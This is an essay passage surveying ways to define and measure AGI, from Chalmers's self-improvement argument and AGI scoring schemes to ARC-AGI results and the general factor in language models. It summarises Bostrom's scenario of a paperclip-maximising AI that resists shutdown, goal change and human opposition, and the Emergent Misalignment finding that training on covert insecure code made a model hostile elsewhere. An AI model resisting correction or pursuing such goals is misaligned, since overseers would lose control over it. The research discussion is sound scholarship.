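Suppose people build a first system whose programming ability is $\delta$ times their own, with $\delta$ greater than 1. By the inequality, that system can build something at least $\delta$ times as good as the best thing its makers could build, and therefore at least $\delta$ times as good as itself. After $n$ generations, the level of $G$ is at least $\delta^n$ times ours. If each generation is 10% better than the last ($\delta=1.1$), $G$ increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If every level of $H$ has some level of $G$ that guarantees it, then $H$ grows without limit too.

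This reasoning doesn't involve ranking people and machines by overall intelligence, so Kelly's examples of squirrels and octopuses don't count against it. It does need a scale for $G$ on which ratios make sense. A mark out of 100 in a programming exam can't rise a hundredfold, but the length of the longest program that a system can write correctly might. Chalmers notes the same difficulty for intelligence, since an argument that works on one measure will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. A narrow capacity is easier to measure, but the narrower it is, the less likely it is to be all that a designer of AI systems needs. An excellent programmer, for example, may be bad at deciding which experiments to run.

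The inequality is the premise most open to doubt. If the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, $G$ keeps rising but levels off about 21% above where it began. Chalmers thinks proportionate growth is plausible because small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design, as between Turing, who gave us the computer, and an average person. That is thin support for a claim about dozens of generations of machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on undersupported assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences don't make up for this.

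The abilities that matter also may not rise with $G$. Chalmers calls whether they would "a substantive open question", though he points out that the link has to hold only for some type of system that people could build. Systems with high $G$ might also be able to create others with high $H$ without having it themselves. He considers lack of motivation the most likely obstacle. People may decide not to build such systems or may forbid them, and the systems may decline to build successors.

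The restatement is awkward for the yardstick view because it makes human level less important. People matter to the argument mainly as the designers who start the chain, and Chalmers accepts that a system well below us overall could in principle start it too, if it could improve itself. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, K. Eric Drexler presented the automation of AI research and development as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Someone who describes AI only by the tasks it automates could therefore still expect an explosion, if those tasks included enough of AI research.

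### Grading by percentile

Governments and companies usually want a yardstick so they can keep track of what AI can do. Meredith Ringel Morris's team at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels for this purpose in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They examined nine earlier definitions and derived six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, and should cover both performance and generality. It should require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should count what a system is capable of whether or not anyone has deployed it, test tasks that people value in real life, and define stages along the way rather than a single endpoint.

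These principles lead to a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson | None at the time |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None at the time |
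| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None at the time |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None at the time |

Level 0 is for tools without AI, such as a calculator. A general system's level is the highest it reaches on most of a wide range of mental tasks, so it may perform well above that level on some of them. For example, ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays in 2023, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging because it did worse at most other tasks.

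The grid deals well with two of the earlier complaints. To settle which humans count, it compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a translation program is measured against people who know both languages. It also avoids averaging marks from unrelated tasks, because a percentile means the same thing in chess as in translation. Rival definitions of AGI fit on the grid too. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging level to the claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, and the Exceptional level to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

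But comparing each skill with its own practitioners sets a strange overall standard, because no one person translates as well as the median translator, reads scans as well as the median radiologist, and matches the median practitioner in most other mental work too. A Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think best fits many earlier ideas of AGI, would therefore have a wider range of skills than any human has ever had.

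Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks belong on the list and how many of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people don't do everything well either. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on 70% of the tasks and the 20th percentile on the rest. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if "most" means 90%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of generality, where Morris and colleagues have only "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes how these levels depend on the number and variety of tasks that a system masters.

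Morris and colleagues chose not to publish a benchmark, partly because they wanted many organisations and disciplines to have a say in it. They suggested one that testers would keep adding to. Testers could then refute a claim that a system had reached some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has turned the human level into a numerical score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI as the mental abilities of a well-educated adult and bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and grouping together those on which the same people tended to do well. The team took ten broad abilities from the theory,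 broke them into narrower ones, and specified tasks for each. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
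| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for storage reflect tests that most people would find easy, such as recalling the next day how a novel draft ended. Both models lost points for retrieval because they often made up facts. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, though newer models had long since replaced them.

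The scores make forecasts easier to check. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Majumdar's objection to AGI timelines does not apply to a forecast this precise.

Critics have concentrated on the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system unable to retain anything new has a more basic defect than a slow one, though each loses the same 10 points. He would give more weight to the abilities that, in people, correlate most strongly with the general factor, a statistical summary of how scores on different tests tend to rise together. He would also consider which abilities others depend on. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Applied to the table, they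 raise GPT-4's total to about 30 and GPT-5's to about 64. They also cut the weight of long-term storage from 10% to 7%, so being unable to retain anything new counts for less than it did under equal weights. Reynolds describes these weights as a starting point that others may revise.

A more radical complaint is that adding up scores at all lets strengths hide weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average of the $n$ scores $s_i$ with a family of averages:

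$$M_p=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p=1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores drag the result down more. Scores of 90 and 10 average 50 when $p=1$, 30 as $p$ approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 when $p=-1$. Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.)

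Fourati is right to treat a missing ability as more than a loss of 10 points, but the exact figures his measure produces mean little. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 depends on the number he chose, and a thousandth of full marks would have given about 31%. Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24% is much closer than 58% to its results on a hard set of reasoning puzzles, but percentages from unrelated tests can easily be close by chance.

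These disputes matter less than they seem to for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 or recognizing when a system has reached human level. GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. A system with full marks in everything scores 100 under any weights and any of Fourati's averages. The weights affect only how far an incomplete system seems from human level, but they can change that greatly. GPT-5 would score 0 if only long-term storage counted and 100 if only mathematics did. With this battery, then, people dispute the distance to human level while it is still far off, but the point of arrival looks clear, which is the opposite of Irving's drive to the Bay Area.

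Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that other weights could be reasonable, and warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, which is sensible but grants critics of a single scale most of what they want.

Because they used an established theory of human abilities, nobody can accuse them of inventing the ten abilities to suit a particular machine. But as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, they still had to decide how to adapt the tests to machines and combine the results. The theory also comes from differences between people, so it can't reveal an ability that nearly all adults share equally, and it may group skills that a machine can have separately. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and doing simple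 arithmetic quickly, but only 3 out of 10 for speed overall, because the other tests measured things like reaction time and how fast it could draw circles with a mouse.

The battery also tests more than whether a machine gets results as good as a person's. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by letting it read a huge amount of text at once, and for its unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't want testers to mistake them for the underlying abilities. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, care only about what a system can do. An employer whose assistant looks up yesterday's instructions in a file may not mind that it never learned them, just as they may not mind a colleague who relies on a diary. The reply is that rereading old text takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable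 as weeks of work accumulate. If so, the weakness should show up in tests of long jobs, which would reduce the need to test for human-like memory separately.

It is also unclear how many people reach this human level. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points represents someone who has mastered every area tested, a higher bar than a college degree, and their table of results includes no people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, says that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Giving the same tests to a few hundred adults would show whether the standard describes an ordinary educated person or hardly anyone.

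### Whether the danger depends on the scale

Some people want a yardstick mainly because they fear what lies beyond the human level. Siegel infers that if there is no scale of intelligence for machines to climb, there is no superintelligence at the top of it to fear. He is right that a truck recogniser's better score is not evidence of a coming threat. But his conclusion follows only if the danger comes from a machine's position on the scale.

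Nick Bostrom's argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* doesn't depend on such a position. He takes intelligence to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and argues that more or less any amount of this skill could go with more or less any final goal. A very capable system therefore need not share human goals. He also argues that some intermediate aims are useful for almost every final goal. In his best-known example, a system exists only to make as many paperclips as possible. It will make more of them if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it acquires more money, materials and computing power. People will object, and they also use materials it could turn into paperclips, so they will lose if the system is much better than they are at getting its way.

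Human ability does matter in the last step, because people are the system's opponents. The system would have to beat them at the things that would decide such a conflict, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and planning ahead, but it could do that and still be very bad at poetry or laundry. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this when they list AI that could start a pandemic and AI that could attack a country's power grid as separate kinds of system, which might arrive before or after AGI. A total of 57 or 95 would be a poor guide to whether either had arrived. Morris and colleagues do attach risks to their levels, with mass job losses likely around Expert and the most extreme dangers at Exceptional and above. They also warn that the order in which a system gains skills matters, since one that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be especially dangerous.

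So Bostrom shows that Siegel's inference fails, because the fear doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. He doesn't show that the danger is likely, which would take evidence that real systems will pursue lasting goals of their own, and that one system, or several working together, will combine the abilities needed to defeat people. Someone who believes that AI will always be specialised can still dispute the second point, but only with evidence about those particular abilities.

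François Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before he published his definition of intelligence. He argued that all intelligence is specialised for a particular situation. A human brain in an octopus's body on the sea floor, for example, might not last more than a few days. He also argued that a mind's surroundings limit what it can do, since most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional, and most of our problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions that no individual could have created. He pointed out that systems that improve themselves already exist and don't improve explosively. Science produces tools that speed up science, but he judged its progress roughly steady even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

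Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence, replied the same year. He answered the first point much as Hassabis would later answer LeCun: a brain can be specialised for the orderly world we live in and still be very general within it. Chimpanzees and humans both have specialised brains, yet only humans have been to the moon, which shouldn't be the case if specialisation prevented large differences in general ability. He also disputed the idea that ability has to build up slowly in a civilisation, citing AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days, with no human games to study, it became stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

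The chimpanzee comparison is a strong reply to the claim that specialisation rules out anything far more capable than us. It is much weaker evidence about how fast such capability could develop, because evolution took millions of years to produce the difference. AlphaGo Zero learned fast, but Go has exact rules and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A program that designs drugs or runs a company has to wait for real-world results, which is the kind of limit Chollet had in mind.

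Chollet's example of science can't show what would happen if researchers themselves improved with each generation, because scientists gained better tools and more colleagues over the period he considered, but their brains stayed much the same. The example does show that a feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee explosive growth, which is the weak point in Chalmers's argument too.

Even if Chollet is right about speed, Bostrom's worry still has some basis. A paperclip-making AI that took thirty years to become more capable than its developers would be no safer at the end than one that took a week, though people would have had much longer to notice what it was doing.

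## Whether training on tasks yields only those tasks

A single AI system could outdo its developers in many fields only if its abilities extended well beyond the tasks it was trained on. Siegel predicted that they wouldn't extend that far. Evidence can test the automation view most directly on this point, and part of his prediction has already failed.

### Siegel's forecast about conversation

In January 2019, Siegel argued that advances in machine learning come almost entirely from supervised learning, and so happen only where there are many labelled examples. He granted that this allowed some impressive work with language, such as translation programs that learned from a huge stock of texts people had translated. But nobody had labelled data for "talking like a person", and he didn't think the problem was well defined. Since he also thought computers could solve only precisely defined problems,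 he concluded that the talkative computers of science fiction were out of reach.

Siegel's second reason was that nobody can work with language without the "general common sense and reasoning" that people use to understand one another. He saw no hint of how a computer could acquire it, less than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How ordinary text became labelled data

Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." If a program hides the last word, the input is "The capital of France is" and the label is "Paris", so this is a labelled example in Siegel's sense, except that nobody had to label it. The same sentence supplies several more. After "The capital of", for example, the label is "France". A text of 1,000 words yields 999 examples, and the web contains trillions of words. (Real systems predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

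To predict the next word well, the model has to use whatever helps in the earlier text. In a phrasebook, the French words depend on the meaning of the English ones before them. In a file of computer code, a comment often describes what the next few lines do. In a novel or an interview, answers follow questions. A model that has learned nothing about translation, programming or conversation will predict these texts badly, even though none of those tasks is named in the training objective.

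A user can then draw on such an ability by writing the start of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with the model GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), published about a month after Siegel's article. They gave it pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, then one more sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 translated badly, though much better into English than into French. It was surprising that it could translate at all, because the team had tried to remove every page that wasn't in English from its training text. They later found only about 10 megabytes of French in some 40 gigabytes of text, not the stock of translations that Siegel thought a translation program needed.

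GPT models needed more code in their training text before they could solve programming problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested models on 164 short programming problems. GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, solved none of them. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. Codex was still trained to predict the next token, so a single objective can produce many abilities, but which ones it produces depends on the training text.

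For conversation, OpenAI eventually collected the kind of data Siegel said was missing. GPT-3 only continued documents, so it might follow a question with more questions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to requests and rank the model's own replies. The team trained the model to imitate the written replies, then used reinforcement learning to favour the kind of reply the contractors ranked highly. People preferred the replies from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

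The contractors' replies are more or less labelled data for talking like a person. But the set used for imitation had only about 13,000 requests, far too few to teach a model English, let alone medicine and law. Training on the replies got the model to use in conversation what it had already learned by predicting text.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this is true of most later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. As evidence, he published the average prediction penalty for OpenAI's models, where lower is better. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 could converse fluently at about 0.99, GPT-4 could usefully reason in steps at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer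 long-standing questions in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from $e^{-0.99}\approx 37\%$ to $e^{-0.76}\approx 47\%$. Pachocki stresses that it would have been hard to foresee which abilities would appear at which scores.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that the figures come from the company's own code. They leave out whatever later training adds, which may be a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, which include practice on chosen tasks.

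### What survives of the forecast

Siegel was right that a model needs some target to improve against, but he wrongly assumed that the target had to be the job people wanted done. Predicting the next word, a precisely defined problem, turned out to be a way to make progress on a badly defined one.

Fluent chatbots are now a problem for his point about common sense. Either they have some, because nobody can work with language without it, or fluent conversation doesn't require it, and he had no reason to expect its absence to hold computers back.

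Other parts of his case never depended on the forecast. His point about the truck recogniser still holds. The arrival of chatbots neither strengthens nor weakens his complaints that intelligence has no clear definition and doesn't lie on one scale, or his doubts about how much work a company can safely leave to a machine.

In the same 2019 report in which he discussed automating AI research, Drexler expected AI to grow as a collection of services, each doing a bounded kind of task. Some of these services would develop new ones. Unlike Siegel, he thought AI could become extremely broad. Together, the services could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, without any one system being a general agent.

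The leading companies instead build much of the breadth into single models. Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a specialised tool for programmers, Claude Code and Codex, but both tools run on general models. To a customer, this can look much like Drexler's services, since a company can instruct the same model to write code in one product and answer complaints in another. The difference matters to anyone trying to predict what AI will be able to do, because a separate service for each task would need its own development project, which outsiders might notice, whereas a general model can acquire an ability that nobody planned. Drexler's argument that AI can be very capable without being one agent with lasting goals still holds, because a model that handles many jobs need not pursue any aim from one job to the next.

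### Practice in one field and results in another

Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the benefits spread by testing more than 20 publicly available models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields.

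The models differed in too many ways to show why, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, using different methods. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did well in other fields too, while those trained to copy worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Training on the same subject could therefore produce broad or narrow results, depending on the training method.

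Cheng, Hao and colleagues found another limit in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers from six fields. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other fields, but improved little at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables without direct training. The team attributes this to the text used in earlier training, which contains plenty of the first three subjects and little of the others.

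This fits the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. The foundation, which runs puzzle tests for AI, concluded that language models "remain bound to task-specific training". That conclusion is too strong, given how far practice in mathematics carried over, but the logic puzzles show that skills don't always transfer.

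Training can also have unwanted effects outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Both tasks could be described as "writing insecure code", but only the first changed the model's general behaviour.

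The best support for the narrow view comes from experiments that change familiar problems. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) altered the variables and constants in 100 questions from a university mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the originals, but its accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points on the altered versions. These changes shouldn't make a question much harder, so the model had probably benefited from having the originals in its training data.

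*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made bigger changes, rewriting 279 difficult problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13, and the models sometimes applied the familiar method anyway. The drop may be partly because the rewritten problems were harder. Companies have also replaced all these models, and a newer one can't have memorised the answer to a question that no mathematician had solved. But the experiments show how a score on well-known problems can exaggerate what a system has learned.

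### Puzzles that a system has not practised

Chollet's ARC puzzles are meant to prevent this by testing how efficiently a system learns something new, in line with his definition of intelligence. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by an unstated rule, such as "fill every enclosed shape with yellow". The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

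The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Scores stayed around or below that level until 2024, when the best competition entry reached 53.5% according to the foundation, or 55.5% according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Much of the gain came from test-time training, which briefly continues a model's training on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. OpenAI's o3 then did well enough that the foundation considered it a breakthrough in reasoning.

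ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each. The foundation tested them on more than 400 people to make sure they were solvable. The best entry in that year's competition, from a team at Nvidia, scored 24%.

As scores rose, the foundation began to suspect that the puzzles were no longer unfamiliar. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check its solutions with a program and train on the correct ones, millions of times. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours by the ARC convention, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had learned the format, but how much of its score came from practice is unclear.

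The foundation had already decided to make the next version interactive. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the aim was to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player had to discover earlier. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

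The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

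A score can be that low because the test rewards efficiency as well as success. If $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number the AI took, the AI's mark for completing it is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

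### Why one model got two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

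For Astra, ARC Prize tested both arrangements. Its Standard harness lets any company's model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the hidden reasoning and to condense long records. The scores on 55 private games were as follows, with "effort" meaning how much reasoning the settings allow:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
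|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Much of what the Standard harness measures is therefore how well a model performs without its earlier reasoning. That is a fair way to compare companies' models, which all face the same restriction, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage under it. But the people who set the baseline could remember their reasoning between moves, so Astra's score with the adapter is the better one to compare with theirs. Many reports made neither comparison properly. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it.

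Unlike some other harnesses, the adapter gives the model no hints about the games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. That harness was a specialised tool in Siegel's sense, and its benefits didn't carry over.

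Astra's score is the best evidence so far that training can give a system the ability to learn tasks it hasn't practised. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

The evidence still has gaps. ARC Prize can keep its games secret, but it can't tell whether a developer trained a model on thousands of similar ones. Efficiency also depends on how it is measured. Astra's best run cost \$18,817, or about \$340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about \$13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real work. ARC Prize lists this among the limits of its test and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

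### Siegel's case for hybrid systems

Siegel now focuses more on how often machines fail than on what they can't learn. In Machine Learning Times' *Incoherent AGI Hype Spurs An Industrywide Pivot To Hybrid AI*, he accepts that generative AI has "remarkable capabilities", but argues that an error rate of 5% or even less can make it too risky for a company to let a system handle customers or insurance claims alone. He recommends training a second model to predict which of the first model's outputs are likely to be wrong, and sending those to a person.

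Suppose a language model fills in 10,000 insurance claims and gets 500 of them wrong. If a risk model picks out the 2,000 most doubtful claims for people to review, and these include 400 of the errors, the other 8,000 go through with 100 errors. The company has automated 80% of the work and cut the error rate on that part from 5% to 1.25%.

Machine Learning Times' *Hybrid AI Emerges To Tame LLMs* describes companies that work this way. Twilio's customer service assistant puts a conversation on hold when it may be about to quote a wrong price or make a promise it can't keep, and a person then decides what to do. Before submitting a claim, some healthcare providers use a model to estimate the chance that the insurer will deny it. Each of these risk models is fitted to one problem and can learn from the company's own records of what went wrong, the kind of labelled data Siegel wrote about in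 2019.

The design is sensible, but Siegel gives no error rates from before and after any company adopted it, and several of his examples come from speakers at a conference he founded. His main evidence of unreliability is a test by the start-up Mercor in which the best system, Gemini 3 Flash, completed only 24% of office tasks. Google has since released newer models, so that figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

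A hybrid system also relies on the breadth that Siegel once thought impossible. Twilio's assistant can respond to whatever a customer brings up because a general language model writes the replies, and the specialised layer only determines when to stop it. That layer is more useful the more often the general model fails, so the case for hybrid systems will weaken if error rates keep falling.

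## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Training a model in one field often makes it better in others, but its abilities may still improve at very different rates. A single number can describe a model with little loss of information if its abilities all rise together, but misleads anyone who relies on it if they don't. Researchers can therefore partly test Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single scale by measuring how closely the abilities are correlated.

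### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The usual measure of this tendency is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together exactly, 0 when neither tends to rise or fall with the other, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. The average correlation between different mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

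Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising such correlations. A simple relative of these methods, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or anyone could increase the variation just by using bigger weights.) Suppose people take four tests, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6. The best weights are then equal, so each is 1/2, and the variance of the weighted sum is

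$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\big(4\times1+12\times0.6\big)=2.8$$

The 4 comes from the variances of the tests, and the 12 from counting each of the six pairs twice. The total variance of the four tests is 4, so this first component accounts for 2.8/4, or 70%, of it. The other three account for 10% each. If the tests were unrelated, every component would account for 25%.

Psychologists speak of a general factor when one component or factor has a positive weight on every test and accounts for much of the variance in scores. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of that variance.

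Spearman thought that a single general ability lay behind the correlations. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without one. Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, that each test draws at random on 60% of them, and that a score is the sum of a person's strengths in those elements. Two tests then use 600 elements each and have, on average, 60% of 600 in common, which is 360. Only the common elements make the two scores vary together, so the expected correlation is

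$$\frac{360}{600}=0.6$$

The first component of four such tests would again account for about 70% of the variance, even though a person's strength in one element does not predict their strength in any other.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading adds to that vocabulary. By adulthood the scores are correlated, even though the model includes no general ability.

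Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the correlation between scores on different tests from the claim that a single underlying capacity causes it. Thomson and van der Maas both accept the correlation but deny that claim. The correlation is enough to justify a summary score, but its cause matters for prediction. Scores that depend on a single capacity should keep rising together on new tests, whereas correlations that come from overlapping tests, or from how abilities happen to develop, could weaken if the tests or the development changes.

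### The general factor in language models

Researchers look for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The early studies disagreed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and skill at predicting text, together accounted for 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. The sample was small for so many tasks, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly.

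Ilić and Gignac used far more models. They started with 3,862 from a public repository, removed those that were too similar, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every correlation was positive, the average was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, more than it usually does in people. Part of the difference arises because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable and raises the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range than a good intelligence test does, since none involved spatial reasoning.

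They also point out that a general factor is not a level of ability. In people, it appears among low scorers as well as high scorers. A group of very weak models could have a strong general factor, so finding one doesn't show that AI is near the human level.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. Within a family, where models share a training recipe but differ in scale, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of computation used in training. Ruan and colleagues also used scores from weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks. So a few components can help predict performance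 on tasks outside the original benchmarks.

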